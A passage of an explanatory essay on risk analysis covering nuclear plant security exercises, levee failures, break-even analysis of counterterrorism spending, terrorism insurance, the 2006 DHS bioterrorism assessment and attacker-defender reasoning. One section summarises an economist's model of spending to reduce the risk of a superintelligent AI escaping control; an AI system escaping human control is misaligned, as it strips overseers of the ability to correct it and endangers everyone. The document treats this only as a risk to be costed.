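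The exercises are mainly useful for finding weaknesses that the operator can correct, which is also the purpose the NRC gives for them. They do not show that a plant has a 91 percent chance of defeating an attack. Even if all 33 had been independent trials of a single defence, two failures would show only that its reliability was at least about 82 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The exercises actually tested many different defences, usually twice per site, and two successes at one site would show only that reliability there was at least about 22 percent, at the same confidence.

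### The dispute over the threat and the pass line

The 2007 notice records complaints that plants didn't have to defend against 19 attackers, the number who carried out the September 11, 2001 attacks. The NRC disagreed, noting that one US government report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation had counted one act by four coordinated teams. It added that these views were only part of the statistical analysis it used to set the size of the attacking force. Since the NRC does not publish the number, outsiders can't judge how well the analysis supports it.

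Under the notice, the threat as a whole should consist of features against which "private security forces should reasonably have to defend". This is partly a decision about who is responsible for what. A citizens' group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, had petitioned for shields round reactors that could withstand a jumbo jet. The NRC held that airport and airline security offered the best protection against air attack. The rule it issued covers attacks by land, water and the internet but not by air, as World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported. A separate 2009 rule required plants to have procedures for aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). Guards can therefore pass every mock attack without anyone having tested the plant against an aircraft.

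The dispute later moved to the exercises. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff planned to evaluate an industry-developed scoring method that would limit how many features of the threat one exercise could combine. The staff wanted scenarios to focus on the "most probable attributes" and to remain reasonable for private guards to face. They acknowledged that people might think the exercises no longer tested the full threat.

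The staff also proposed letting operators help write the scenarios and dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which they thought had encouraged a win-or-lose attitude. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners agreed to use the results for learning and to give operators the larger role. They also decided that, after the inspection cycle that ends in 2028, the NRC should observe one exercise run by the operator instead of running its own. Until then, the NRC says, it will keep the power to review and approve scenarios.

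Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, called the planned replacement a "stage-managed event" in the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). Passing a mock attack is informative because someone with a reason to find the plant's weaknesses has looked for them, and the plant's owner has less reason to look hard. The NRC's staff had listed uneven scenario quality and doubts about independence among the drawbacks of giving operators a larger role. But operators know their plants well, and the staff hoped they would test conditions that inspectors traditionally had not.

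A further proposal would change what plants must prevent but keep the design basis threat for sabotage. Plants must currently prevent significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published in June, would let them choose instead to prevent any release of radiation above a set dose limit. Suppose attackers wreck the cooling system and the core melts, but the containment building keeps the release below the limit. The same guards facing the same attack would fail the present requirement but meet the new one.

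The NRC argues that the change would suit new reactors that have no conventional core, and that existing plants could comply by continuing to prevent core damage. Lyman objects that it would tolerate attacks causing larger radioactive releases than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident (*US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026). The NRC would also drop the minimum of ten armed responders per plant and let operators work out how many they need. The proposal was evidently not yet final in late October, when gHale reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations under the same presidential order (*Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, 2026).

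### Two ways a pass can mislead

A defence that its designers consider adequate can still fail, as the levees and flood walls of New Orleans did. Engineers built them to withstand the surge from hurricanes of a chosen severity, the *design storm*. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the system failed in two ways, according to the National Research Council. In some areas the surge rose above the level the defences were designed for, and water poured over the top. In others the defences collapsed before the water reached that level, because the soil beneath them was weaker than the engineers had expected.

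Where water came over the top, the planners had tested against too mild a scenario. Even a perfect calculation of the levees' strength could not have revealed that mistake, because it was done for a smaller surge. Other defences collapsed early because their capacity had been overestimated, although the scenario was severe enough. More soil samples or a larger margin might have helped there.

A safety margin protects against errors only up to its own size. Suppose engineers calculate that a flood wall can resist 1.4 times the load of the design storm. If the soil has 60 percent of the strength they assumed, and the wall's resistance falls in proportion, the wall can resist only 0.84 times that load. The National Research Council observes that such uncertainties exist in deterministic design as much as in probabilistic analysis, but that safety factors hide them.

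The length of a defence matters as well. One breach can flood everything behind it, so testing one typical section does not show that the whole defence will hold. If a ring of levees has 100 sections, each with a 99 percent chance of holding in the design storm, and their failures are independent, the whole ring has a 37 percent chance of holding. If each section has a 99.9 percent chance, the ring has a 90 percent chance. Sections that share the same soil may hold or fail together, which would make the ring more likely to hold than these figures suggest.

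### Is choosing the severity a judgement of likelihood?

Critics can object that a sufficiency test depends on likelihood from the start, because planners use it to choose the scenario. A planner who studies an earthquake that badly injures 300 people, rather than one that injures 30,000, usually does so because the larger one is too unlikely. California's planners openly consider likelihood when they choose their scenarios. When the NRC (2026) announced its June proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, praised it for "focusing on credible risks". Calling a risk credible involves a rough judgement of likelihood, as does Gardiner's condition that the worst case be a credible threat.

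The choice can also determine the result. With the same 24 working ambulances, the town's test gives these answers:

| People badly injured | Load including the margin (ambulance-hours) | Capacity (ambulance-hours) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 187.5 | 480 | Pass |
| 200 | 375 | 480 | Pass |
| 300 | 562.5 | 480 | 5 ambulances short |
| 600 | 1,125 | 480 | 33 ambulances short |

A council that wants to save money can choose the scenario with 200 injured, and an ambulance chief who wants a larger fleet can choose the one with 600. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake. They disagree largely about which earthquakes are likely enough to prepare for, and the test cannot settle that.

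The objection is correct that likelihood matters in choosing a scenario, but it is not the only consideration. The NRC's criterion for the design basis threat also depends on what it is fair to expect of private guards. The objection also means that the town's pass at 200 injured doesn't show it is safe enough, unless someone has separately judged that worse earthquakes are rare enough to accept.

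But the test still shows that if the earthquake badly injures 300 people and closes the bridge, the town will be five ambulances short of its requirement. The council and the ambulance chief can both accept this finding, and it still holds when geologists revise their estimates. The planner can also make the choice of severity less important by reporting the largest load the town could handle. Its ambulances could carry 256 badly injured people with the margin, or 320 without it. Anyone with a view about likelihood can then ask how often an earthquake would badly injure more people than that.

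The result holds only for the scenario the planner specified, and the town may still fail in a milder one. A smaller earthquake in the afternoon might badly injure only 200 people but trap the ambulances in traffic, so that a round trip takes three hours. The load would then be 600 ambulance-hours even without the margin, and the town would fail the check. Similarly, guards who can repel an armed assault may not notice a single employee tampering with a valve.

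Canada's nuclear regulator deals with this limitation by using both kinds of analysis. Hessel (2010), in *Blending deterministic and probabilistic arguments in the regulatory decision making*, explains that the regulator relies mainly on deterministic analysis to show that radiation doses stay within limits for accidents inside the design basis. Probabilistic analysis also covers accidents beyond the design basis, and can identify weaknesses that deterministic analysis would miss.

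### What a shortfall leaves undecided

The council can learn from a shortfall how many ambulances it lacks under its own requirement, but not whether they are worth buying. Similarly, mock attacks can provide evidence about whether seven armed responders would stop the specified attackers as well as ten would, but not about whether three more salaries are worth paying. The NRC's separate cost rules cover that question.

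Suppose the town's five extra ambulances would cost $1 million a year, save 20 lives in the severe earthquake, and have no other use. If the earthquake comes every ten years on average, the town will spend about $10 million per earthquake, or $500,000 per life saved. If it comes every 10,000 years on average, the town will spend about $500 million per life saved.

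## Deciding how much a precaution is worth

Dividing the cost of the town's ambulances by the lives they would save gives a price per life. Cost-benefit analysis goes a step further and puts the whole effect of a precaution into money. Let *p*₀ and *L*₀ be the event likelihood and the loss without the precaution, and *p*₁ and *L*₁ the likelihood and loss with it. The yearly benefit is

p₀L₀ − p₁L₁

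or the expected loss without the precaution minus the expected loss with it. The precaution passes if this benefit is larger than its yearly cost. The earlier break-even formula covered precautions that reduce the loss but not the likelihood, such as a fire door. This one also covers precautions that make the event rarer, such as a lock.

Suppose a security measure would cut the chance of a $50 billion loss by a fifth. If the chance is 1 percent a year, the measure lowers it to 0.8 percent, and the expected loss falls from $500 million to $400 million, a benefit of $100 million a year. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the expected loss falls from $50 million to $40 million, a benefit of only $10 million. If the measure costs $40 million a year, it is worth buying at 1 percent but not at 0.1 percent, and it breaks even at 0.4 percent.

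The planner can take the $50 billion from a severity scenario and might get the fifth from trials of the measure. Neither source shows whether the chance is 1 percent or 0.1 percent, and the benefit is proportional to that chance.

The benefits of two precautions don't simply add up. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cause a $50 billion loss, so the expected loss is $500 million a year. One measure would cut the chance to 0.8 percent, and another would cut the loss to $40 billion. Either measure alone is worth $100 million a year. With both, the expected loss is $320 million, so the pair is worth $180 million. If each costs $90 million a year, the planner should buy only one, because adding the other would save $80 million.

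### Adequate protection and the backfit rule

US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to apply a test of this kind to some safety measures and forbids it to do so for others. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC must ensure that nuclear plants give the public "adequate protection". A 1985 rule allowed the NRC to order *backfits*, changes at plants it has already licensed, only if the extra safety justified the expense, with some exceptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in court that the act never let the NRC consider cost.

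In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument but struck down the rule anyway. It found two tiers of protection in the act. The NRC must require adequate protection at every plant, and must ignore cost both when deciding what that means and when enforcing it. It may also order improvements beyond that level, and for those it may consider cost, even through a strict cost-benefit analysis. The 1985 rule failed because the NRC's explanation suggested that officials would weigh cost when deciding what adequate protection meant, and would ignore it only when enforcing standards they had already set.

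The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the court upheld the new version the next year, according to a summary by the law reporter ELR, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989). For ordinary backfits, the text in force in July 2026, in the eCFR's *Backfitting*, still requires the NRC to find a "substantial increase" in overall protection and conclude that the increase justifies the cost at that plant. The NRC skips this test when a plant is breaking existing rules, when a change is necessary for adequate protection, or when the NRC is "defining or redefining" what counts as adequate. The last exemption addresses the fault the judges had found. If two designs would both give adequate protection and the NRC has to prescribe one, it may still choose the cheaper one.

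Suppose three more armed responders on every shift at a nuclear plant would cost $2 million a year and cut the chance that a specified attack succeeds from 10 percent to 5 percent. If a successful attack would cost $100 billion, the expected annual savings are $5 billion times the yearly likelihood of such an attack. The responders pay for themselves if that likelihood is above 0.04 percent, or 1 in 2,500. Mock attacks could help estimate the 10 and 5 percent figures, but not the likelihood of an attack. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides that the plant lacks adequate protection without the three responders, it must require them, and nobody has to estimate that likelihood for a cost-benefit test.

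Adequate protection "is not absolute protection", as the judges noted, so setting its level involves judging likelihood, just as choosing a severity scenario does. The level officials set determines whether a new valve is compulsory whatever it costs or subject to a cost test.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) safety tests may become more numerical. Power Magazine reported in July 2026 that an executive order told the NRC to replace qualitative safety tests with data-backed thresholds focused on "credible, realistic risks". That month the NRC proposed letting operators use quantitative risk results to show that a change to a plant brings no more than a minimal increase in risk, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

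### Break-even analysis in US regulation

Other agencies have to compare costs and benefits without the failure records that reactor engineers have. US agencies have long had to submit cost-benefit analyses to a unit of the White House budget office for review. When an agency can't estimate the chance of an attack, it can report how large the benefits would have to be to justify the rule. This is called *break-even analysis*, or threshold analysis in the budget office's terminology.

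The office's 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, recommends such an analysis as one aid to judgement. The office replaced the circular in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed it to withdraw the replacement and reinstate the 2003 text. That text also lets an agency present several scenarios without likelihoods when the science is very uncertain. Farber (2022) complains in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* that the circular gives no advice on how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results.

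Sunstein, who ran the reviewing unit in President Obama's first term, wants agencies to rely on break-even analysis more than the circular does. He thinks the method is most useful when an agency can put a lower or upper bound on the benefits, because that may be enough to show whether they exceed the cost. An agency without a bound can borrow one from another estimate. For example, the roughly $9 million that US agencies then used as the value of preventing one death could serve as an upper limit for nonfatal injuries. He also defends putting numbers on regulation more broadly, arguing that officials who don't will fall back on anecdotes, intuitions and the claims of interest groups.

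Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, replies that agencies turn to break-even analysis only when they can't make a reliable central estimate, and questions whether their upper and lower bounds would be any more reliable. Officials tend to dismiss rare disasters, and he lists their failures to foresee that terrorists might fly jets into buildings, that a deep-water oil rig might blow out, and that a tsunami might cause a reactor meltdown. An agency that has approved similar projects for some years without an accident may treat a small risk as no risk, and the people who review its work may share these habits.

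He also warns against asking only whether the benefit will *probably* exceed the cost. Suppose a $40 million rule has a 95 percent chance of saving $10 million a year and a 5 percent chance of saving $2 billion. The benefit will probably be less than the cost, but the average benefit is $109.5 million.

Defenders of break-even analysis have a good answer to this last point. Sunstein allows the bounds to be estimates of expected value, and an agency that compares the average benefit with the cost gets the right answer in the example. The argument about bias is harder to dismiss. Defenders can say that the same officials would be biased under any method, and Farber concedes that some of this bias may simply come from being human. But he worries that a break-even figure looks firmer than it is. An agency can calculate to the dollar what a rule must save and then compare the result with a guess.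 If the agency publishes both numbers and explains the guess, outsiders can challenge it.

According to Mueller and Stewart's *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), a 2008 rule on railway security went ahead without that comparison. A rail company complained that the Transportation Security Administration had examined what an attack on a rail car might do but not how likely one was. Another submission asked what share of the total risk the rule would remove. The agency answered that it had not tried to quantify the reduction because "risk is dynamic". A changing likelihood is a reason to avoid a single estimate, but a break-even calculation can be done without one.

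The same agency's full-body airport scanners show how such a calculation works. Mueller and Stewart put their cost at $1.2 billion a year. Suppose the scanners would stop half of the bombers who would otherwise get through, and that each successful bombing would cost $10 billion. The scanners would then break even with one such bomber about every four years. If a bombing would cost $50 billion, one about every 21 years would be enough. A reader who doubts that such bombers come that often, or that the scanners would stop half of them, can see which number to dispute.

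### What counterterrorism spending would have to prevent

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, wanted to apply this reasoning to the whole increase in US domestic security spending after September 11, 2001. They put the increase at more than $1 trillion over the decade. For 2009, they counted $85 billion in extra direct spending by governments and companies, and $47 billion in indirect costs, such as delays to air passengers and the deaths of people who drove to avoid airport queues. These figures leave out the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

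They found that the Department of Homeland Security described the likelihood of attack with adjectives such as "high" and "imminent", and could find only one published figure for how much any of its measures reduced risk. In 2010, a National Research Council committee had similarly found that the department often gave most weight to consequences, which were easier to estimate, and less to threats. The committee called this an unacceptable way of dealing with uncertainty.

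We can use Mueller and Stewart's figures to calculate how many attacks the extra spending would have to prevent each year, beyond those that earlier measures would have stopped. The losses per attack in this table are illustrative.

| Loss from each attack | To repay $85 billion a year | To repay $132 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 850 attacks a year | 1,320 attacks a year |
| $5 billion | 17 a year | 26 a year |
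| $50 billion | 1.7 a year | 2.6 a year |
| $500 billion | One every 6 years | One every 4 years |

If the typical attack were a small bomb, the spending would be very hard to defend. A supporter would have to argue that it prevents disasters far larger than most attacks, or that attempts would have been far more common without it. Mueller and Stewart point out that officials' early fears were badly wrong. Shortly after the September 11 attacks, intelligence estimates of the number of al-Qaeda operatives in the country ran as high as 5,000, and New York's mayor later recalled that security experts had expected dozens more attacks.

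That record is limited as evidence against the spending because nobody observed *p*₀, the likelihood of attack without the extra security. Few attacks would have occurred if the threat was small, but also if the security was working. There is some evidence that security can deter attacks. Woo's *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (2005) describes how the United States spent several hundred million dollars protecting its embassies after the 1998 bombings in Kenya and Tanzania. In 2003, terrorists scouted a US diplomatic post in Turkey, but its tight security kept them from planning an attack. Bombs did hit the British consulate in Istanbul and the local offices of the bank HSBC.

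The Istanbul case also shows why a calculation for one building can overstate the benefit. Protecting an embassy might cut its yearly chance of an attack from 2 percent to 0.5 percent but raise the chance at a nearby consulate from 1 percent to 2 percent. If either attack would cost $100 million, the embassy's expected loss falls by $1.5 million a year and the consulate's rises by $1 million. Protection costing between $0.5 million and $1.5 million a year would then be worthwhile for the embassy's owner but not for the two countries together.

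### Insuring against a bomb

Terrorism insurance involves one decision that needs a probability estimate and another that doesn't. Suppose an insurer covers 12 office buildings around one city junction, together worth $900 million. Its engineers calculate that a truck bomb of a specified size at the junction would cause $360 million of insured damage.

To set a price, the insurer has to know how often such a bomb is likely to go off. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is $360,000 a year, and the premiums must cover at least that plus the insurer's expenses. At 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $36,000. An insurer that set its premiums for 1 in 10,000 when the true likelihood was 1 in 1,000 would lose money on average, though it might not find out for centuries.

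Suppose the insurer also has a rule that no single event may cost it more than $300 million. The bomb would exceed that limit by $60 million, however likely it is. The insurer can stop insuring some of the buildings or pay another insurer to cover part of the loss. To choose between these, it may again need a likelihood, because the other insurer will charge for the risk.

Woo, who worked for the catastrophe-modelling company RMS and wrote his paper for a submission to Congress, blames the insurance industry for failing to monitor how much risk it had concentrated in one place before September 11, 2001. To find out, insurers would have needed a map and a sufficiently severe scenario. The harder part was imagining the loss of the whole World Trade Center.

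Woo, whose company sold the models, is also optimistic about pricing. He argues that large attacks don't arrive at random, as a simple average of past attacks would imply. After an attack, a government can tighten borders and strengthen security, which changes the chance of the next one, whereas it can't prevent a second hurricane. He treats terrorists as calculating opponents who choose the weakest valuable target, and uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to estimate where they will strike. Insurers were less confident. In 2005, they were still reluctant to commit capital to US terrorism risk, and government support under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the TRIA of Woo's title, was helping to keep cover available.

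### Jones's estimate for AI catastrophe

The cost-benefit test is hardest to apply to an event that has never happened. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies it to the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone, either because people misuse it or because a superintelligent system escapes control. He takes the development of AI as given and asks how much the present generation should spend to make it safer.

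US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person, about $85,000. Spread over 10 or 20 years, that amount would justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year if the money removed the whole risk.

Spending probably wouldn't eliminate the risk, so Jones built a model that limits what money can do. Without any spending, the chance of extinction is δ₀, which he sets at 1 percent for a single danger that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before and further reduces what people can consume. The best amount to spend is the one at which another dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth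 of safety.

With these values, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best amount to spend changes sharply with the assumed probability. The figure for 0.3 percent in this table comes from solving his equation with his other values unchanged.

| Chance of extinction without spending | Best spending, as a share of yearly output |
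|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

Spending falls to zero at a probability of about 0.24 percent. Below that, even the first dollar is worth more spent on consumption than on safety. Halving the value of a life to $5 million lowers the best share to 8.3 percent, just as halving the probability does, because the model multiplies the two. Jones counts only people alive today. Adding an equal number of future people, each with twice the remaining life of the average American today, raises the best share from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

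Jones also ran the model 10 million times, drawing values at random from ranges for the effectiveness of spending, the value of life, the time until the danger arrives and the chance of extinction, which he spread evenly from 0 to 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent. It was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1 percent in 65 percent of them. When he widened the range for the chance of extinction to 0 to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and 13 percent of runs gave zero.

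These averages depend on drawing every value between 0 and 2 percent with equal chance. This applies the principle of insufficient reason again, and Jones could have chosen another range, as his second set of runs shows. A government also has to pick one amount without knowing which of the 10 million cases is true, and the amount that does best on average across the cases is generally not the average of the best amounts for each.

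Jones's more modest conclusion is easier to defend. He told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". According to the article, his modelling suggests spending at least 1 percent of US output, or more than $310 billion a year. With his main values, spending that much is justified if the chance of extinction is above about 0.26 percent. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, so the spending would be justified even if those estimates were 19 times too high.

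The effectiveness of the spending is less certain, because there is no record to measure it from. If spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk, and spending a full year's output would remove only a fifth of that fifth, the best choice under the model would be to spend nothing unless the chance of extinction from AI were above about 1.8 percent. For someone who puts the chance at 1 percent, these assumptions alone would cut the best level of spending from 15.8 percent of output to zero.

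## Ranking risks and dividing a limited budget

A precaution can pass a cost-benefit test and still not be the best use of the money. Governments usually can't afford every worthwhile precaution, so they have to decide which risks to tackle first. A severity scenario for each risk isn't enough to decide this.

Suppose risk A would kill 100,000 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, while risk B would kill 1,000 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 20. Risk A is 100 times as severe, but its expected loss is 10 deaths a year, compared with 50 for risk B.

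Ranking A and B by severity alone gives the same order as assuming they are equally likely, but B is 500 times as likely as A. A would rank first by expected deaths only if its yearly chance were above 1 in 2,000. Someone who gives extra weight to very large disasters might put A first anyway, but would still need a rough idea of how likely it is. Severity alone is enough to rank two risks only when the more severe one is also at least as likely.

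### Ranking projects instead of risks

Even a correct ranking of risks doesn't show where to spend the money. Suppose the planner can afford only one of two projects, one that would halve the likelihood of risk A and one that would cut the likelihood of risk B by 2 percent.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if it happens | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Yearly chance | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 50 |
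| Reduction the money would buy | 50% | 2% |
| Expected deaths averted a year | 5 | 1 |

The money does five times as much good when the planner spends it on the smaller risk. This could easily happen if the government has worked on risk B for decades and already taken the cheap measures against it.

The planner needs only rough likelihoods for this comparison. Halving A's likelihood saves an expected 50,000 lives multiplied by A's yearly chance, and the 2 percent cut saves 20 lives multiplied by B's yearly chance, so the project against A is better as long as A is more than 1/2,500 as likely as B. With B at 1 in 20, A's yearly chance has to be above 1 in 50,000, so the estimate of 1 in 10,000 could be almost five times too high without changing the choice.

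Likelihood doesn't affect the ranking when every project deals with the same event. The 2010 review by the National Research Council describes how the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey chose protection for one of its facilities. A computer simulation of a bomb blast showed that the damage could be worse than the authority's engineers had thought. Analysts then compared several combinations of reinforcement and physical security, and managers chose one that suited their budget and tolerance for risk. If all the options would only limit the damage from that blast, its likelihood multiplies the benefit of each by the same number and can't change their order. Likelihood would matter if one option also deterred attackers, or if the managers were deciding whether to spend the money at a different facility.

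Scores can obscure the quantity a planner needs. The same review criticises a security index that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) developed for groups of important sites. In an example with invented data for downtown Chicago, protective measures raised the index from 52.48 to 68.78, and the presenters reported "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant 31 percent fewer expected deaths, 31 percent less expected damage or something else, so nobody could compare the result with a project that averts five deaths a year. The reviewers added that if the two scores were accurate only to within 20 percent, the true order could be the reverse.

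### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

In 2004, a presidential directive told DHS to assess biological threats every two years, partly to help the government set priorities for research and preparedness. DHS completed the first assessment in 2006, with the research organisation Battelle as its contractor. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) describe the method in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. The assessment covered 28 disease agents, 27 natural and one engineered. Dozens of specialists in biological weapons estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as the attackers choosing a particular target, choosing a particular agent and obtaining it.

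The analysts arranged these steps in an *event tree*, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way. They multiplied the probabilities along each path to get the probability of that sequence, and used computer models to estimate how many people it would kill or make ill. They then combined the results into a risk for each agent and ranked the agents.

The method came from the study of accidents at nuclear power plants. Battelle's Richard Denning told reviewers in August 2006 that adapting it to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward", according to slides that DHS (2008) later published. But terrorists, unlike failing reactor pumps, can time an attack to do the most harm.

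At DHS's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment and published its findings in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The committee objected mainly that the experts had to supply the probabilities of the terrorists' choices. It held that for a problem this complex, the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It said analysts should start with what the attackers want, what they can do and what they can see of US defences, and work out which attack would serve them best.

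One of the three models it proposed has three stages. The government makes investments that attackers can see, the attackers choose their best attack given those investments, and the government responds with whatever it has bought. The analyst looks for the investments that leave the country best off after all three stages.

Suppose there are ten possible attacks, nine of which would kill 100 people and one of which would kill 10,000. Experts who can't tell which one the terrorists prefer might give each a 10 percent probability, for an expected death toll of 1,090. But if the terrorists want to kill as many people as possible and know which attack would do so, the next attack will kill 10,000.

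Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the committee, illustrate this with the attacks of September 11, 2001. They argue that experts using the 2006 method would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk seem insignificant. This criticism is only partly fair, because a tree that divides the total risk among thousands of paths can be expected to give a single path a small figure, and the analyst can add the paths up again. The better criticism, as in the invented case, is that the tree spreads probability over many attacks when a capable attacker would concentrate on a few.

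The committee also found mathematical mistakes and disease models that needed more data than anyone had. DHS had *normalised* its results, giving each agent's risk as a share of a total it did not publish. The committee wanted decision makers to have some sense of the actual size of the risks. It concluded that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected these faults.

### The department's reply

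DHS saw a draft of the review early in 2008 and rejected most of its case. DHS (2008) responded that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they estimated the probabilities. The committee was not convinced. It wrote, in a passage reprinted in the National Academies' *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013), that such estimates make sense only if the experts have analysed the attackers' whole decision, and that it saw no evidence they had.

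DHS also criticised the alternatives, arguing that a model in which terrorists always choose the most harmful attack amounts to planning for the worst case. It said that maximising the harm from a biological attack involves many complicated steps, and that even the US government, with its advanced models, could not always predict the result. In its view, analysts would need to know what terrorists *believe* an attack would achieve, and there was even less evidence about that. The objection is reasonable, because in the case with ten possible attacks, the figure of 10,000 deaths is right only if the terrorists can identify the deadliest one, and 1,090 may be closer if they can't.

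On normalisation, DHS replied that its White House customers had wanted relative risks. Relative risks are enough for dividing a fixed budget, but not for deciding how large the budget should be. Suppose one agent accounts for 60 percent of the total risk and another for 40 percent, and the same money could halve either. The money should go to the first agent, whatever the total is. But officials need the total to decide whether to fund a $100 million programme that halves the first agent's risk, because it would save 3 lives a year if the total is 10 expected deaths a year, and 3,000 if it is 10,000.

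DHS found only one real mathematical mistake, in a formula for repeated attacks, and said it did not affect the normalised results. DHS also said that a second, simpler analysis had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the ranking. Outsiders could not check these claims because the full 2006 report was secret.

DHS also commissioned Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, director of a university centre for terrorism risk research, to consult seven risk experts. According to Ezell and von Winterfeldt's letter, which DHS attached to its response, five agreed that event trees and probabilities were useful for analysing terrorism. The five included Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and John Garrick, who with Stanley Kaplan had defined risk using probabilities. The other two had reservations about relying on these tools alone and wanted to add other methods. The experts were answering a general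 question and did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment, so their answers support probabilistic analysis of terrorism but not the way DHS had done it.

When the final review came out, DHS announced that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations.

### Natural hazards and terrorism compared

By 2010, the National Research Council had also reviewed DHS's risk analysis as a whole and judged its models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state of the art and adequate for near-term decisions. Analysts can estimate how often a river floods from decades of measurements, extend that record with geological traces of older floods, and check predictions against what later happens. The results are still uncertain, often by a factor of 3 to 10. An error of a factor of 10 could put risk A above risk B in the earlier example, or leave the project against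 A worth less than the one against B.

The reviewers found none of DHS's methods for other risks adequate to support its decisions, because nobody had tested whether the methods were valid and reliable. The reviewers also had "serious doubts" about the bioterrorism assessment and thought DHS's planned changes were too small.

They also found that the Department of Health and Human Services, an important customer that buys vaccines and drugs for use after a biological attack, had declined to rely on either the 2006 or the 2008 version. Its staff had received a document without the software or the underlying data, so they could not change an assumption and see the effect. The staff wanted, for instance, to group all the attacks whose victims would need help with breathing, because some preparations would be useful against several agents. For those preparations, the ranking of the agents within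 the group matters much less. But a DHS official told the reviewers that other customers, including the Department of Defense, were satisfied.

Likelihood was also a problem in allocating grants. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of DHS, used a risk formula to divide money among states, cities and ports. In most grant programmes, the threat of attack counted for 20 percent of the risk and the consequences for 80 percent, but the agency cut the weight on threat to 10 percent in some. The National Research Council gives two reasons for the cut. Estimates of threat drew on current knowledge and could miss a new kind of attack, while the grants paid for long-term improvements. The programmes with the lower weight also prepared communities for other disasters, so the agency wanted terrorism to have less influence on them.

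The change could alter which city ranked first. Suppose one city scores 90 out of 100 for threat and 50 for consequences, while a larger city scores 30 and 60. If the formula adds the weighted scores, the first city leads 58 to 54 under the old weights, and the larger city leads 57 to 54 under the new ones.

Giving less weight to a poor estimate may be sensible, but the agency still has to judge likelihood, because even a weight of zero would rank places as though an attack were equally likely in each. The agency had already set every applicant's vulnerability to the same value because it lacked the staff to assess them one by one. Population dominated the measure of consequences, so the reviewers observed that the formula nearly used population as a stand-in for risk, and asked the agency to say so openly.

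### Estimates that defeat themselves

Unlike an earthquake, an attacker may respond to a threat assessment or to the defences that follow from it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a defender whose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. The attacker then carries out the third, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen, whatever order the experts choose.

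An attacker who doesn't know which attack would work might instead try whichever one the defender considers most likely to succeed. The experts' top prediction would then always come true, but so would one made at random.

Both stories require the attacker to see the experts' ranking, which governments can keep secret. Guards, barriers and closed roads are harder to hide. Analysts who ignore how attackers react to these defences may miss attacks that a defence moves elsewhere, as in the Istanbul example. The National Research Council's 2010 review warns that they may also undervalue a defence that deters attackers.

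### Two ports and one budget

Secrecy doesn't solve the whole problem, because the attacker may also know things that the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox show this with an attacker who can make only one attack and a defender who can defend only one target, such as one of two port cities. Both sides start out knowing that an attack has a 60 percent chance of success on the easier port and a 30 percent chance on the harder one. The attacker cares only about succeeding.

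A successful attack on an unprotected port would kill 1 million people. The defender can protect one of two ports heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port. Protection doesn't change the attacker's chance of success.

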